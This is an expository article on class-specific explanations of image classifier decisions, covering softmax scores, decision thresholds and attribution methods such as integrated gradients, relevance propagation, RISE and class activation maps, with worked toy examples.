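# Class-specific explanations of image classifier decisions, and how they change with the decision threshold

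## Scores, thresholds and explanations of a class decision

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and gives a number to each class on a fixed list, for example 0.88 to "cat" and 0.12 to "dog". A rule then turns the numbers into a decision. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a classifier made a particular decision. Researchers therefore build class-specific explanations, which mark the pixels that counted as evidence for one class in one image.

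Much of the practical interest in explanations comes from classifiers that reach the right answer for a bad reason. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the best model in the PASCAL VOC object-recognition challenge recognised horses partly from a copyright tag in the corner of many horse photographs. The tag was in the benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed it. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) measured a similar dependence on background in a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds. Its accuracy was 98% on birds against their usual background and 41%, worse than guessing, on birds against the other kind's background.

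### From pixels to probabilities

A convolutional network, the usual design for images, processes the picture in layers. Its last convolutional layer outputs a coarse grid of features, in which each position corresponds to a region of the image. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies the features by that class's own weights and adds up the products to get the class's logit.

Logits have no fixed range. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) reports "gazelle" logits of 23.7 in VGG-16 and 18.3 in ResNet-50 for the same photograph of a gazelle. Neither number alone determines the network's confidence, which also depends on the logits of the other classes.

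A very small classifier makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that an image consists of four patches: fur (F), ears (E), whiskers (W) and a collar (C). Each letter equals 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is masked, that is, hidden behind a neutral stand-in. There are two classes, with these logits:

- cat logit = 2F + 2E + W
- dog logit = 2F + C

Fur counts equally for both animals, ears and whiskers count only for the cat, and the collar counts only for the dog. With all four patches visible, the cat logit is 5 and the dog logit is 3. The margin is the logit of the class in question minus the logit of a rival, so the cat's margin over the dog is 2.

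To get probabilities, most single-label classifiers apply the softmax function. If zₖ is the logit of class k, then

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Every output is positive, the outputs add up to one, and a larger logit always gives a larger probability, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes. In the four-patch example the cat probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) = 0.881, which leaves 0.119 for the dog.

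With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) applied to the difference between the two logits. Bridle showed this in 1990, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) retraces the result. The cat probability is therefore σ(2), and it depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 100 to both would not change it. With any number of classes, a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction.

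Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so one class can gain probability only if others lose it. This makes sense if an image can have only one label. Where several labels can apply at once, designers usually give each output its own sigmoid. *EUFCC-340K* (2024), which presents a dataset for tagging objects in museum and library collections, includes a baseline of this kind, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each tag. If such a network produced the logits 5 and 3, the probabilities would be σ(5) = 0.993 for "cat" and σ(3) = 0.953 for "dog", and a user could reasonably accept both labels.

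### From probabilities to decisions

The simplest decision rule picks the class with the highest probability, so it always produces an answer, even when that probability is low. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, the highest among its thousand classes.

The alternative is to accept a class only if its score reaches a decision threshold, τ. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) write this rule as f(x) ≥ τ and set τ at 0.7 for a classifier of handwritten digits. At that threshold, the user would reject the greyhound and accept the cat in the four-patch example, which scores 0.881. If τ were 0.9, the user would reject the cat too.

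Moving τ trades one kind of error for another. Take ten test images, five of cats and five of other things. Suppose that a classifier gives the cats probabilities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, and the other images 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. A confusion table counts the four possible outcomes, here at three thresholds:

| τ | Cats accepted | Cats missed | Others accepted (false alarms) | Others rejected |
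|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 removes both false alarms but misses three more cats. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing τ, since it is 70% at both 0.5 and 0.7 even though the mistakes differ. When a class is rare, accuracy can be misleading. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a mailbox in which only 0.01% of messages are spam. A filter that let everything through would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no spam.

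The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the rates of true and false alarms it produces. At τ = 0.7 in the table, the classifier accepts 60% of the cats and 20% of the other images. The best operating point depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a lender that accepts an applicant with a fairly high probability of default because the interest rate compensates for the risk. Changing the threshold doesn't change the network's weights, so the same trained model can lead to opposite decisions about the same image in two places of use. An explanation that refers only to the model's score will be identical in both.

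### Attribution maps, baselines and masking

An attribution map is an array of numbers giving each pixel or region's contribution to a class score. It is called a heatmap when drawn in colour over the image. The class being explained is the target class, which need not be the class the classifier predicted. For example, a user can request the "dog" map of an image that the network has labelled "cat". Grabska-Barwińska distinguishes attribution maps, which have signed values, from saliency maps, which record only how important a region is. A negative number in an attribution map means evidence against the class.

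Her simplest illustration is a linear classifier of handwritten digits. She multiplied each pixel's value by its weight for a given class, and the products added up exactly to the logit. In an image of a 3, nearly all the ink contributed positively to the class "3". In an image of a 6, most of the pixels contributed negatively to the class "1". The contributions in the four-patch example add up in the same way. The cat map is F = 2, E = 2, W = 1, C = 0, which sums to 5, and the dog map is F = 2, E = 0, W = 0, C = 1, which sums to 3.

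For linear models of this sort the main attribution methods agree. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* lists four that all return weight times input:

- occlusion, which hides one input at a time and records the drop in the score;
- Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added;
- integrated gradients, which accumulates the score's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one;
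- the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer.

The four-patch example is linear, so the explanation methods all give the same map of the cat logit. Real networks are not linear, and the methods give different maps for them. Even in the linear case, we have to choose which number the map should explain, and that choice matters a great deal.

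The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) allows the explained score to be either a logit or a softmax probability. Many methods use the logit because a map built from the slope of the probability almost vanishes when the classifier is most certain. The slope of the cat probability with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and below 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2014 to avoid this problem by analysing logits, and Grabska-Barwińska follows them, but a logit leaves out the competing classes.

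Many methods also need a baseline, a reference image that supposedly carries no evidence. The map distributes the difference between the actual image's score and the baseline's score across the image. In the four-patch example, the baseline is the image with every patch masked. Both of its logits are 0 and its cat probability is 0.5, so the cat map accounts for the rise in the cat logit from 0 to 5. Carter and colleagues say a baseline should not lead to a noteworthy decision, and this one meets that condition at τ = 0.7 because 0.5 is below the threshold. Photographs have no obvious empty version. A uniform grey image is a common choice, but *Saliency Maps* warns that the choice of baseline has a big effect on the result.

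Masking raises the same difficulty one region at a time. A standard network cannot take an image with missing pixels, so the experimenter has to replace them with their average colour in the dataset, black, a blur or an in-fill. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also allows the replacement to come from another picture. Carter and colleagues found that average values and values drawn at random from the data shifted predictions by roughly the same amount, while zeros shifted them more, which suggests that a block of zeros itself acts as information. Grabska-Barwińska adds that removing scattered pixels creates fine, high-contrast patterns, which tend to badly degrade a network's performance wherever they occur in the image. A drop in the score after masking can therefore come from the lost evidence, the replacement, or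 both.

Uncovering more of an image can also change the predicted class or lower its probability. Kelly and Chockler show a small set of pixels that a ResNet-50 classifies as "ladybug", the same label it gives the full photograph. When they restored a few more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The effect is milder in the four-patch example, where the ears alone give a cat probability of 0.881 and adding the collar lowers it to 0.731.

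### Three questions about one decision

Someone who asks why the classifier accepted "cat" may want to know what raised the cat score, what favoured "cat" over "dog", or what was enough to cross the threshold. In ordinary speech these run together. In the four-patch example they have different answers, and most of the numbers needed are in the logits themselves:

| Patch | Part in cat logit | Part in dog logit | Part in margin |
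|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ears | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Collar | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

**What raised the cat score?** Fur and ears raised it equally, with some contribution from the whiskers. This explains the cat logit correctly, but it is a doubtful explanation of the cat probability. The general reason is that, as Setpal and Liu prove, adding the same arbitrary map to the maps of all classes leaves every probability unchanged. If the weight on fur were 50 instead of 2 in both logits, every image would receive the same probabilities, but the cat map would rate fur as 25 times as important as ears.

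**What favours "cat" over "dog"?** The answer leaves out fur and counts the collar as evidence against the cat. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduces a heatmap method of that name, shows a similar effect in a single photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. For the target class "cat", the version of the method that used logits highlighted both animals, and the version that used softmax probabilities separated them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern in randomly selected bird photographs for which the classifier had a serious second candidate. Maps made from logits looked much alike for the two leading species, while maps from probabilities were almost complementary.

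The objection to single-logit maps does not apply to a classifier with one output and a sigmoid. The logit alone determines the probability, because there is no other class logit to offset it. Setpal and Liu accept that the map of such a logit is already contrastive, since it contrasts the class with its absence.

With the threshold τ at 0.7, the ears alone are enough to cross it, since the cat probability is still 0.881 when everything else is masked. With only the fur visible, the probability is 0.5, despite the fur's weight in the cat logit.

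Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a sharper example of how a feature can matter to the score but not to the decision. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the decision is yes when the score is at least 1. With all three features equal to 1, the score is 22. The Shapley value of A₃ is 10 and those of the other two features are 6 each, so A₃ looks like the most important input. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. The researchers accept that the Shapley values describe the score accurately, but object to reading them as an explanation of the decision.

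The choice of explanation method depends on the question. Heatmaps of a single class score, such as gradient maps, occlusion maps and class activation maps, show which parts of the image raised that score. Contrastive explanations use the margin or the softmax probability to show what favours one class over another. Methods for studying the threshold include sufficient subsets, which are sets of pixels that keep the score at or above τ when the rest are masked, and graphs that trace how confidence changes as regions are masked or restored.

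### The decision threshold and the heatmap cut-off

Drawing the map often involves a second threshold. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, for instance, has heatmaps that display only values above 10% of relative amplitude. This cut-off determines which pixels appear or count as important, and it does not affect what the classifier accepts. If a user displays only values above 1.5 in the cat map, the fur and ears remain visible and the whiskers disappear, while the cat probability stays at 0.881. If the user instead raises the decision threshold τ from 0.7 to 0.9, the classifier rejects the cat and the map of the cat logit does not change.

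## Heatmaps that assign one class score to pixels

In the four-patch example, the entries of the cat map add up to the cat logit, so the map accounts for the whole score. Many researchers think every explanation of a classifier's decision should have this form. The classifier decides by comparing a score with a threshold, so anyone who knows how much each pixel added to or subtracted from the score knows what caused the decision.

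Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out this view in general terms. They take a classifier whose output f(x) is positive when it detects the class and negative when it does not. They then look for contributions Rᵢ, one for each pixel i, such that

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ Rᵢ.

They argue that a yes or no alone is sometimes of limited value to an expert who has to check where in the image the evidence lies.

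A map that only ranks pixels does not show how much of the score the top region accounts for. Each region has a share if the contributions add up to the change in the output, a requirement known as completeness. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of a network's activity score, while all other pairs supplied −3%. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as what gives the size and sign of contributions a meaning.

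Heatmaps are hard to test because nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare them against. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of the explanation method from the faults of the model and the side effects of altering the image. So they stated the conditions that a fair division of the score must meet, and looked for a method that meets them.

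### The class gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates the class logit S:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

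The vector w is the class gradient. It gives the rate at which the logit would change if a pixel's value increased slightly, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values and so three rates, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among them. Their map is therefore a saliency map and cannot show evidence against the class.

Their own reason for preferring logits to probabilities came from a related experiment, in which they generated images that maximised a class's score. A class's softmax probability can rise simply because the other classes' logits fall, and the images they generated by maximising probabilities were less clear.

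The gradient carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used colour-based segmentation to turn their maps into object outlines and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With a network trained only on image labels, not object positions, they had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

But finding the object is a different task from dividing the score among pixels. A gradient measures how a small change to a pixel would affect the score, and the pixel's contribution to the current score may be much larger or smaller. Bach and colleagues object that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its gradient there. The gradient may also point towards a nearby peak in the score, whereas the user wants to know what separates this image from one that would get a different decision.

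### Gradient times input

The simplest fix is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value, which divides a linear classifier's score exactly among the pixels. This also works in some deep networks. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network behaves like a linear classifier. For any one image, it has one weight for each pixel, plus constants from the biases, which are fixed numbers added inside the units.

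Grabska-Barwińska shows that without biases, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the logit. Biases leave part of the logit, which can be large, unassigned to any pixel. She computed the same kind of product at successive layers of the ordinary ResNet-50 that gave the gazelle a logit of 18.3, and at many layers the products added up to a negative number. After she reduced the biases to zero and retrained the network, it recovered more than 99% of its performance, and the products at every layer added up to the new logit, 20.2.

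This let her test whether completeness improves an explanation. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best unsigned maps hardly changed, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her result counts against the strong form of the view. However, she judged each map by how much of the image she could remove, in the order the map ranked the pixels, before the label changed, so a map that ranks the pixels well will pass whatever its entries add up to.

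### Integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input does not help when the score has stopped responding. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Consider a function with one input, x, whose output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 otherwise. Between a baseline of x = 0 and the actual input of x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and this rise must be due to x because there is no other input. Yet the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0.

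Their method, integrated gradients, collects the slope along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. For input i of a network F,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to the actual picture. In the example, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 from then on, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly the rise in the output. Completeness holds for any number of inputs and for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere:

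Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. With five steps, the example has slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Users can detect this error because they know from completeness what the total should be. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total.

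Because the path starts where the score still responds, integrated gradients can also divide a probability that has levelled off. Suppose that the patches in the four-patch example can fade in gradually. The cat probability rises from 0.5 with everything masked to 0.881 with everything visible, and the method divides the rise of 0.381 as follows:

| Patch | Share of the cat logit | Share of the rise in cat probability |
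|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 0 |
| Ears | 2 | 0.381 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 0.190 |
| Collar | 0 | −0.190 |

Both columns are complete. They differ about the fur because they divide different numbers, and completeness gives no guidance on which number to divide.

The argument for the method is that it meets several conditions besides completeness. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero share. An input that has no effect on the function must get zero. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same map, even if they are built differently (implementation invariance). The map of a weighted sum of two networks must be the weighted sum of their maps. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing implies that only methods that integrate along a path meet all these conditions. The straight line is the only single path that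 always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

Averages over several paths also meet the conditions, but they can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method adds the inputs one at a time in both orders, averages the results and assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either division is "somewhat subjective", so a reader who accepts every condition must still decide which one is fair.

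### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues divide the score by a different procedure, which needs no path through other images. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and the connection from i to k has weight wᵢₖ, neuron i receives from neuron k the amount

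Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

The sum runs over all neurons that feed k. The relevance of neuron i is the total it receives from the layer above, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

A network with three inputs, all equal to 1, shows the steps.

1. Hidden neuron A receives 2 from the first input and 1 from the second, so its activation is 3. Hidden neuron B receives 1 from the second input and 1 from the third, so its activation is 2.
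2. The output gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of −1. The score is 6 − 2 = 4.
3. Going back, A receives a relevance of 4 × 6/4 = 6, and B receives 4 × (−2)/4 = −2.
4. A passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. B passes −1 to the second and −1 to the third.

The inputs receive relevances of 4, 1 and −1, which add up to the score, as do the hidden-layer relevances of 6 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation property. The rule needs an adjustment wherever the denominator is zero. For this small network, which has no biases, gradient times input gives the same three numbers.

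Conservation alone is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues point out. They construct a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the four-patch example, this rule would divide the cat's margin over the dog by giving the ears 1, the whiskers 0.5 and the collar 0.5. The total is still 2, but the collar now appears as evidence for the cat. Bach and colleagues therefore define relevance propagation as a set of constraints and accept that several rules, producing different heatmaps, can satisfy them. Later researchers have used this freedom to build contrastive versions of the method.

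Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method lacks implementation invariance. They show two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different relevance maps for the same input. Training could produce either network, depending on its random starting point, so the difference between the maps may be accidental. The objection is serious if the goal is to explain the function from images to scores, but less so if the goal is to trace the calculation inside one network. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes implementation invariance because it works with functions, but allows that attribution methods may also depend on the implementation.

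Bach and colleagues also tie the meaning of relevance to a particular decision threshold. They treat a score of zero as maximal uncertainty and convert a probability to a score by subtracting 0.5. A positive total relevance then means that the image passed a threshold of 0.5. If the threshold for cats were instead τ = 0.7, an image with a cat probability between 0.5 and 0.7 would be rejected but still have a positive total.

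### Masking the image and watching the score

Masking methods need only the network's outputs, while gradient and relevance methods need access to its internals. In occlusion, the oldest masking method, the experimenter slides a grey square across the image and records how far the class probability drops at each position. The resulting map is simple to interpret, but it can miss evidence that appears twice in the image. If either of two eyes is enough for a full score, hiding one doesn't lower the score, so the map assigns zero to both.

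Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid this by hiding many regions at once, at random. For an image I, a class score f and N random masks Mᵢ, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ).

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the proportion of masks that keep the pixel. Each mask is weighted by the class score of the image it leaves visible, and the heatmap is the weighted average of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that, if we ignore the masks' softened edges, a pixel's value is the mean score over the masks that keep it.

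Petsiuk and colleagues mask images with random grids rather than masking pixels independently, because scattered changes to pixels can shift a network's scores sharply. For each mask, they draw a 7 by 7 grid, keep each cell with probability one half, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also gave a score to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data. They also report noisy maps, especially where objects vary in size, because a few thousand masks are only a small fraction of those possible.

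The values in a RISE map are not shares of the score. Take the two eyes again, with a score of 1 if at least one is visible and 0 if neither is, and add a background patch that has no effect. For integrated gradients, let the score rise in proportion to the visible evidence until it reaches 1. If RISE keeps each patch half of the time, the methods give:

| Method | Left eye | Right eye | Background |
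|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

RISE gives the background 0.75 because at least one eye is visible in three quarters of the masks that keep the background. RISE ranks the patches correctly, but its value for the background is far from the background's actual contribution.

Prediction difference analysis changes what goes into the gap. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, treat the contents of a hidden patch as unknown and average the classifier's probability over plausible contents. They sample these from a statistical model that predicts a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from the 14 by 14 region around it, and ten samples per patch turned out to be enough. They then compare the odds of the class, p/(1 − p), with and without the patch:

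weight of evidence = log₂ odds(with the patch) − log₂ odds(without it).

The patches overlap, so each pixel gets the average value of the patches that contain it. A positive value means that removing the patch would make the classifier less confident in the class, and a negative value means it would become more confident. In the four-patch example, with a neutral stand-in instead of sampling, the ears score 2.89, the whiskers 1.44, the collar −1.44 and the fur 0. With two classes, the log odds are proportional to the margin, so the method gives a contrastive answer here.

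In one of their photographs, a cockatoo's face counted for "cockatoo" and parts of its body counted against it, a distinction that a gradient map without signs could not have shown. The authors think the network probably treated the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

Sampling from the surroundings is slow and makes low scores harder to interpret. A patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. When Zintgraf and colleagues instead filled the gaps with patches from other photographs, easily predicted parts of a saxophone were marked as important. They regard the lower scores from sampling the surroundings as an improvement, since such pixels are redundant. But a low score may then mean that the neighbours could replace the patch, even though the network used it. The analysis took between 20 and 70 minutes per image,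 depending on the network.

### The baseline problem

All of these comparisons depend on the baseline, the input that stands in for missing evidence. In the one-input example, the input x = 2 has an attribution of 1 when the baseline is 0. With a baseline of −1, where the output is −1, the attribution is 2. With a baseline of 1.5, where the output is already 1, it is 0. Each attribution is complete and correct for its own baseline.

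The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph always get a score of zero. If a network recognised a black cat by the colour of its fur, the map would leave out the blackest parts of the fur.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that a baseline should meet two conditions. Its class score should be near zero, so that the attributions divide the score itself rather than a difference between two scores. It should also carry no signal, because someone could construct a picture of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant", and the map would then reflect the microscope. They say a black image meets both conditions in object recognition. A noise image would also carry no signal, but they find that black may give cleaner edges.

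Not every classifier gives black images scores near zero. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) reports that its classifiers, which have a separate sigmoid for each class, give relatively high scores to all classes when the image is completely black. In a softmax network with a thousand classes, the class probabilities for any image average 0.001, so almost every class will score near zero on a black image whether or not the network treats the image as empty. A near-zero score in such a network is therefore little evidence that a black image is a neutral baseline.

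*Saliency Maps* describes an experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant to all images and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations changed, including those from integrated gradients. The integrated gradients maps changed because the baseline stayed at zero, which no longer corresponds to the same picture after the shift. If the baseline shifts with the images, integrated gradients gives the same map as before. This corrects for a change of units but does not help in choosing the original baseline.

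Some researchers replace the single baseline with many. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with randomly drawn baselines, the attributions add up to the score minus the mean score of the baselines. Prediction difference analysis applies the same idea to one patch at a time.

Bach and colleagues also describe a variant of their method that needs a second image. They choose one that is close to the original and leaves the classifier exactly undecided, so that the map explains the original's distance from the decision boundary. Finding such an image requires a separate search, and different boundary images can give different maps.

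The problem is easy to see in masking methods. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may get a high score for "balloon". In that case, the shape of the mask has added evidence that was not in the picture.

### A network trained to produce the masks

Stalder and colleagues replace the repeated masking with a second network, the explainer, which learns to predict the result. The explainer takes an image and outputs one mask per class in a single pass, at the image's full resolution. Each mask value lies between 0, which blacks out the pixel, and 1, which keeps it.

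The classifier's weights stay fixed while the explainer trains. For each training image, the procedure merges the masks of the classes that are present and applies the merged mask to the image. The training loss has four parts:

- The classifier should give the correct labels to the masked image.
- On the rest of the image, its probabilities should be as even as possible across the classes.
- The masks should be small, with a lower and an upper limit on the area of each correct class's mask.
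- The masks should be smooth.

To test whether the masks were specific to their class, the authors took photographs that contained a given class, applied the masks of various classes and recorded the softmax probability that VGG-16 gave to the original class. They averaged over nine heatmap cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. For photographs of cats, the mean "cat" probability was 72.8% without a mask, and the masks changed it as follows:

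| Method that made the mask | With the cat mask | With the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| Learned explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Earlier learned method, adapted | 72.6% | 59.2% |

Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients, comes closest to the learned explainer. The RISE masks for cat and dog leave nearly the same probability, so they do little to separate the two animals. The comparison favours the learned explainer because it was trained to optimise almost the same thing that the test measures.

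Speed is a clearer advantage. The explainer took 8 seconds to process 210 images with VGG-16, while RISE took an hour and a quarter, although the explainer first needed up to 12 hours of training on that dataset. The results for outlining whole objects were mixed. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG-16, 74.6% of the explainer's pixels agreed with hand-drawn outlines, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM. On the COCO photographs with ResNet-50, the explainer reached 65.3%, below both Grad-CAM and the 70.4% that an empty mask would score.

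Stalder and colleagues found that masked images produce lower logits overall, and they used slightly different decision thresholds for masked and unmasked images when they compared accuracy on the two.

It is less certain that the masks explain the classifier. The explainer learns from the correct labels as well as from the classifier's responses, and the authors concede that in rare cases it may have learned to detect an object better than the classifier does. There is also some evidence that the masks do reflect the classifier. In one photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer produced a substantial bottle mask, which suggests that it had picked up the classifier's mistake. The masks for "train" also included the tracks, as did those of the other methods. However, the masks do not divide the class score among the pixels. A value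 of 1 marks a pixel to keep but does not show how much that pixel contributed to the score.

### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from when image classifiers were convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, attention matrices determine how much information each token takes from every other token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares explanation methods on both kinds of network, includes one that averages the attention matrices within each layer and accumulates them across layers. The resulting map shows how information could flow from the patches to the output. It is the same whichever class the user asks about, because the attention weights do not depend on that choice.

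Researchers make a map class-specific by including the class score in its calculation. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) credits Chefer and colleagues with a version of relevance propagation that does this. The paper criticises many later methods that combine attention and gradients for using the gradients only to weight the attention heads (the parallel attention matrices within a layer), when the gradients could direct the flow of relevance between tokens.

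The proportional rule does not apply directly to attention, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes how the AttnLRP method handles this. An attention layer multiplies the attention matrix by the tokens' contents, or values, so the method first splits the relevance between these two factors while preserving the total. It then passes the attention matrix's share back through the softmax that produced the matrix. The softmax's inputs are products of two other sets of numbers, the queries and the keys, and the method splits the relevance between them in the same way.

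Conservation can still fail. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind conserve relevance only in transformers where every patch can attend to every other throughout the network. On other designs, they either stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning. One cause is a normalisation layer whose output stays the same when its whole input is scaled. The products of input and gradient at such a layer add up to zero, so the relevance disappears there. The heatmap still has bright and dark areas, so only a check of the total would reveal that it no longer accounts for the score.

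*LibraGrad* (2024) corrects gradients by rebalancing them as they pass back through the network. On MLP-Mixer-L, a patch-based network without attention, this raised one pixel-removal score for gradient times input from 61.8 to 79.3, where a random pixel ordering scores about 50. This score measures how well the map ranks the pixels, not whether their contributions add up to the class score.

Transformer heatmaps that share a method name can be calculated differently. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of published adaptations of Grad-CAM, found several that apply gradients directly to attention weights, which is a different calculation from the original. Many papers also omit which layer they used, or whether they averaged the attention heads before or after weighting them by the gradients. Either choice can change the heatmap for the same image, class and network.

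## Class activation maps and networks whose score adds up over regions

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, the class activation map (CAM), which works only for networks whose final layers make the class logit a sum over positions in the image. The map lists the terms of that sum, so it needs no separate rule for dividing the logit among those positions.

### The class activation map

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used networks with global average pooling between the last convolutional layer and the final linear layer. The convolutional layer outputs channels, each a small grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. The pooling step reduces each channel to its average, and the linear layer computes the logits from these averages.

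For the target class, let wₖ be the weight on channel k and b the bias. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and the grid has Z positions, the logit is

S = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

The two sums can change places, which gives

S = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j).

M is the class activation map. Its average over all positions, plus the bias, equals the logit exactly. Zhou and colleagues fixed the bias at zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy, so their maps account for the whole score. The map has an implicit baseline, a grid on which every channel is zero, which real images may never produce.

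Maps for different classes use the same channels with different weights. For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map covered the round upper part and the "palace" map the flat lower part. Because the map M is linear in the weights, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map divides the difference between the two class scores exactly among regions, apart from any difference in their biases. Methods such as CASE and DiffCAM construct their contrasts differently.

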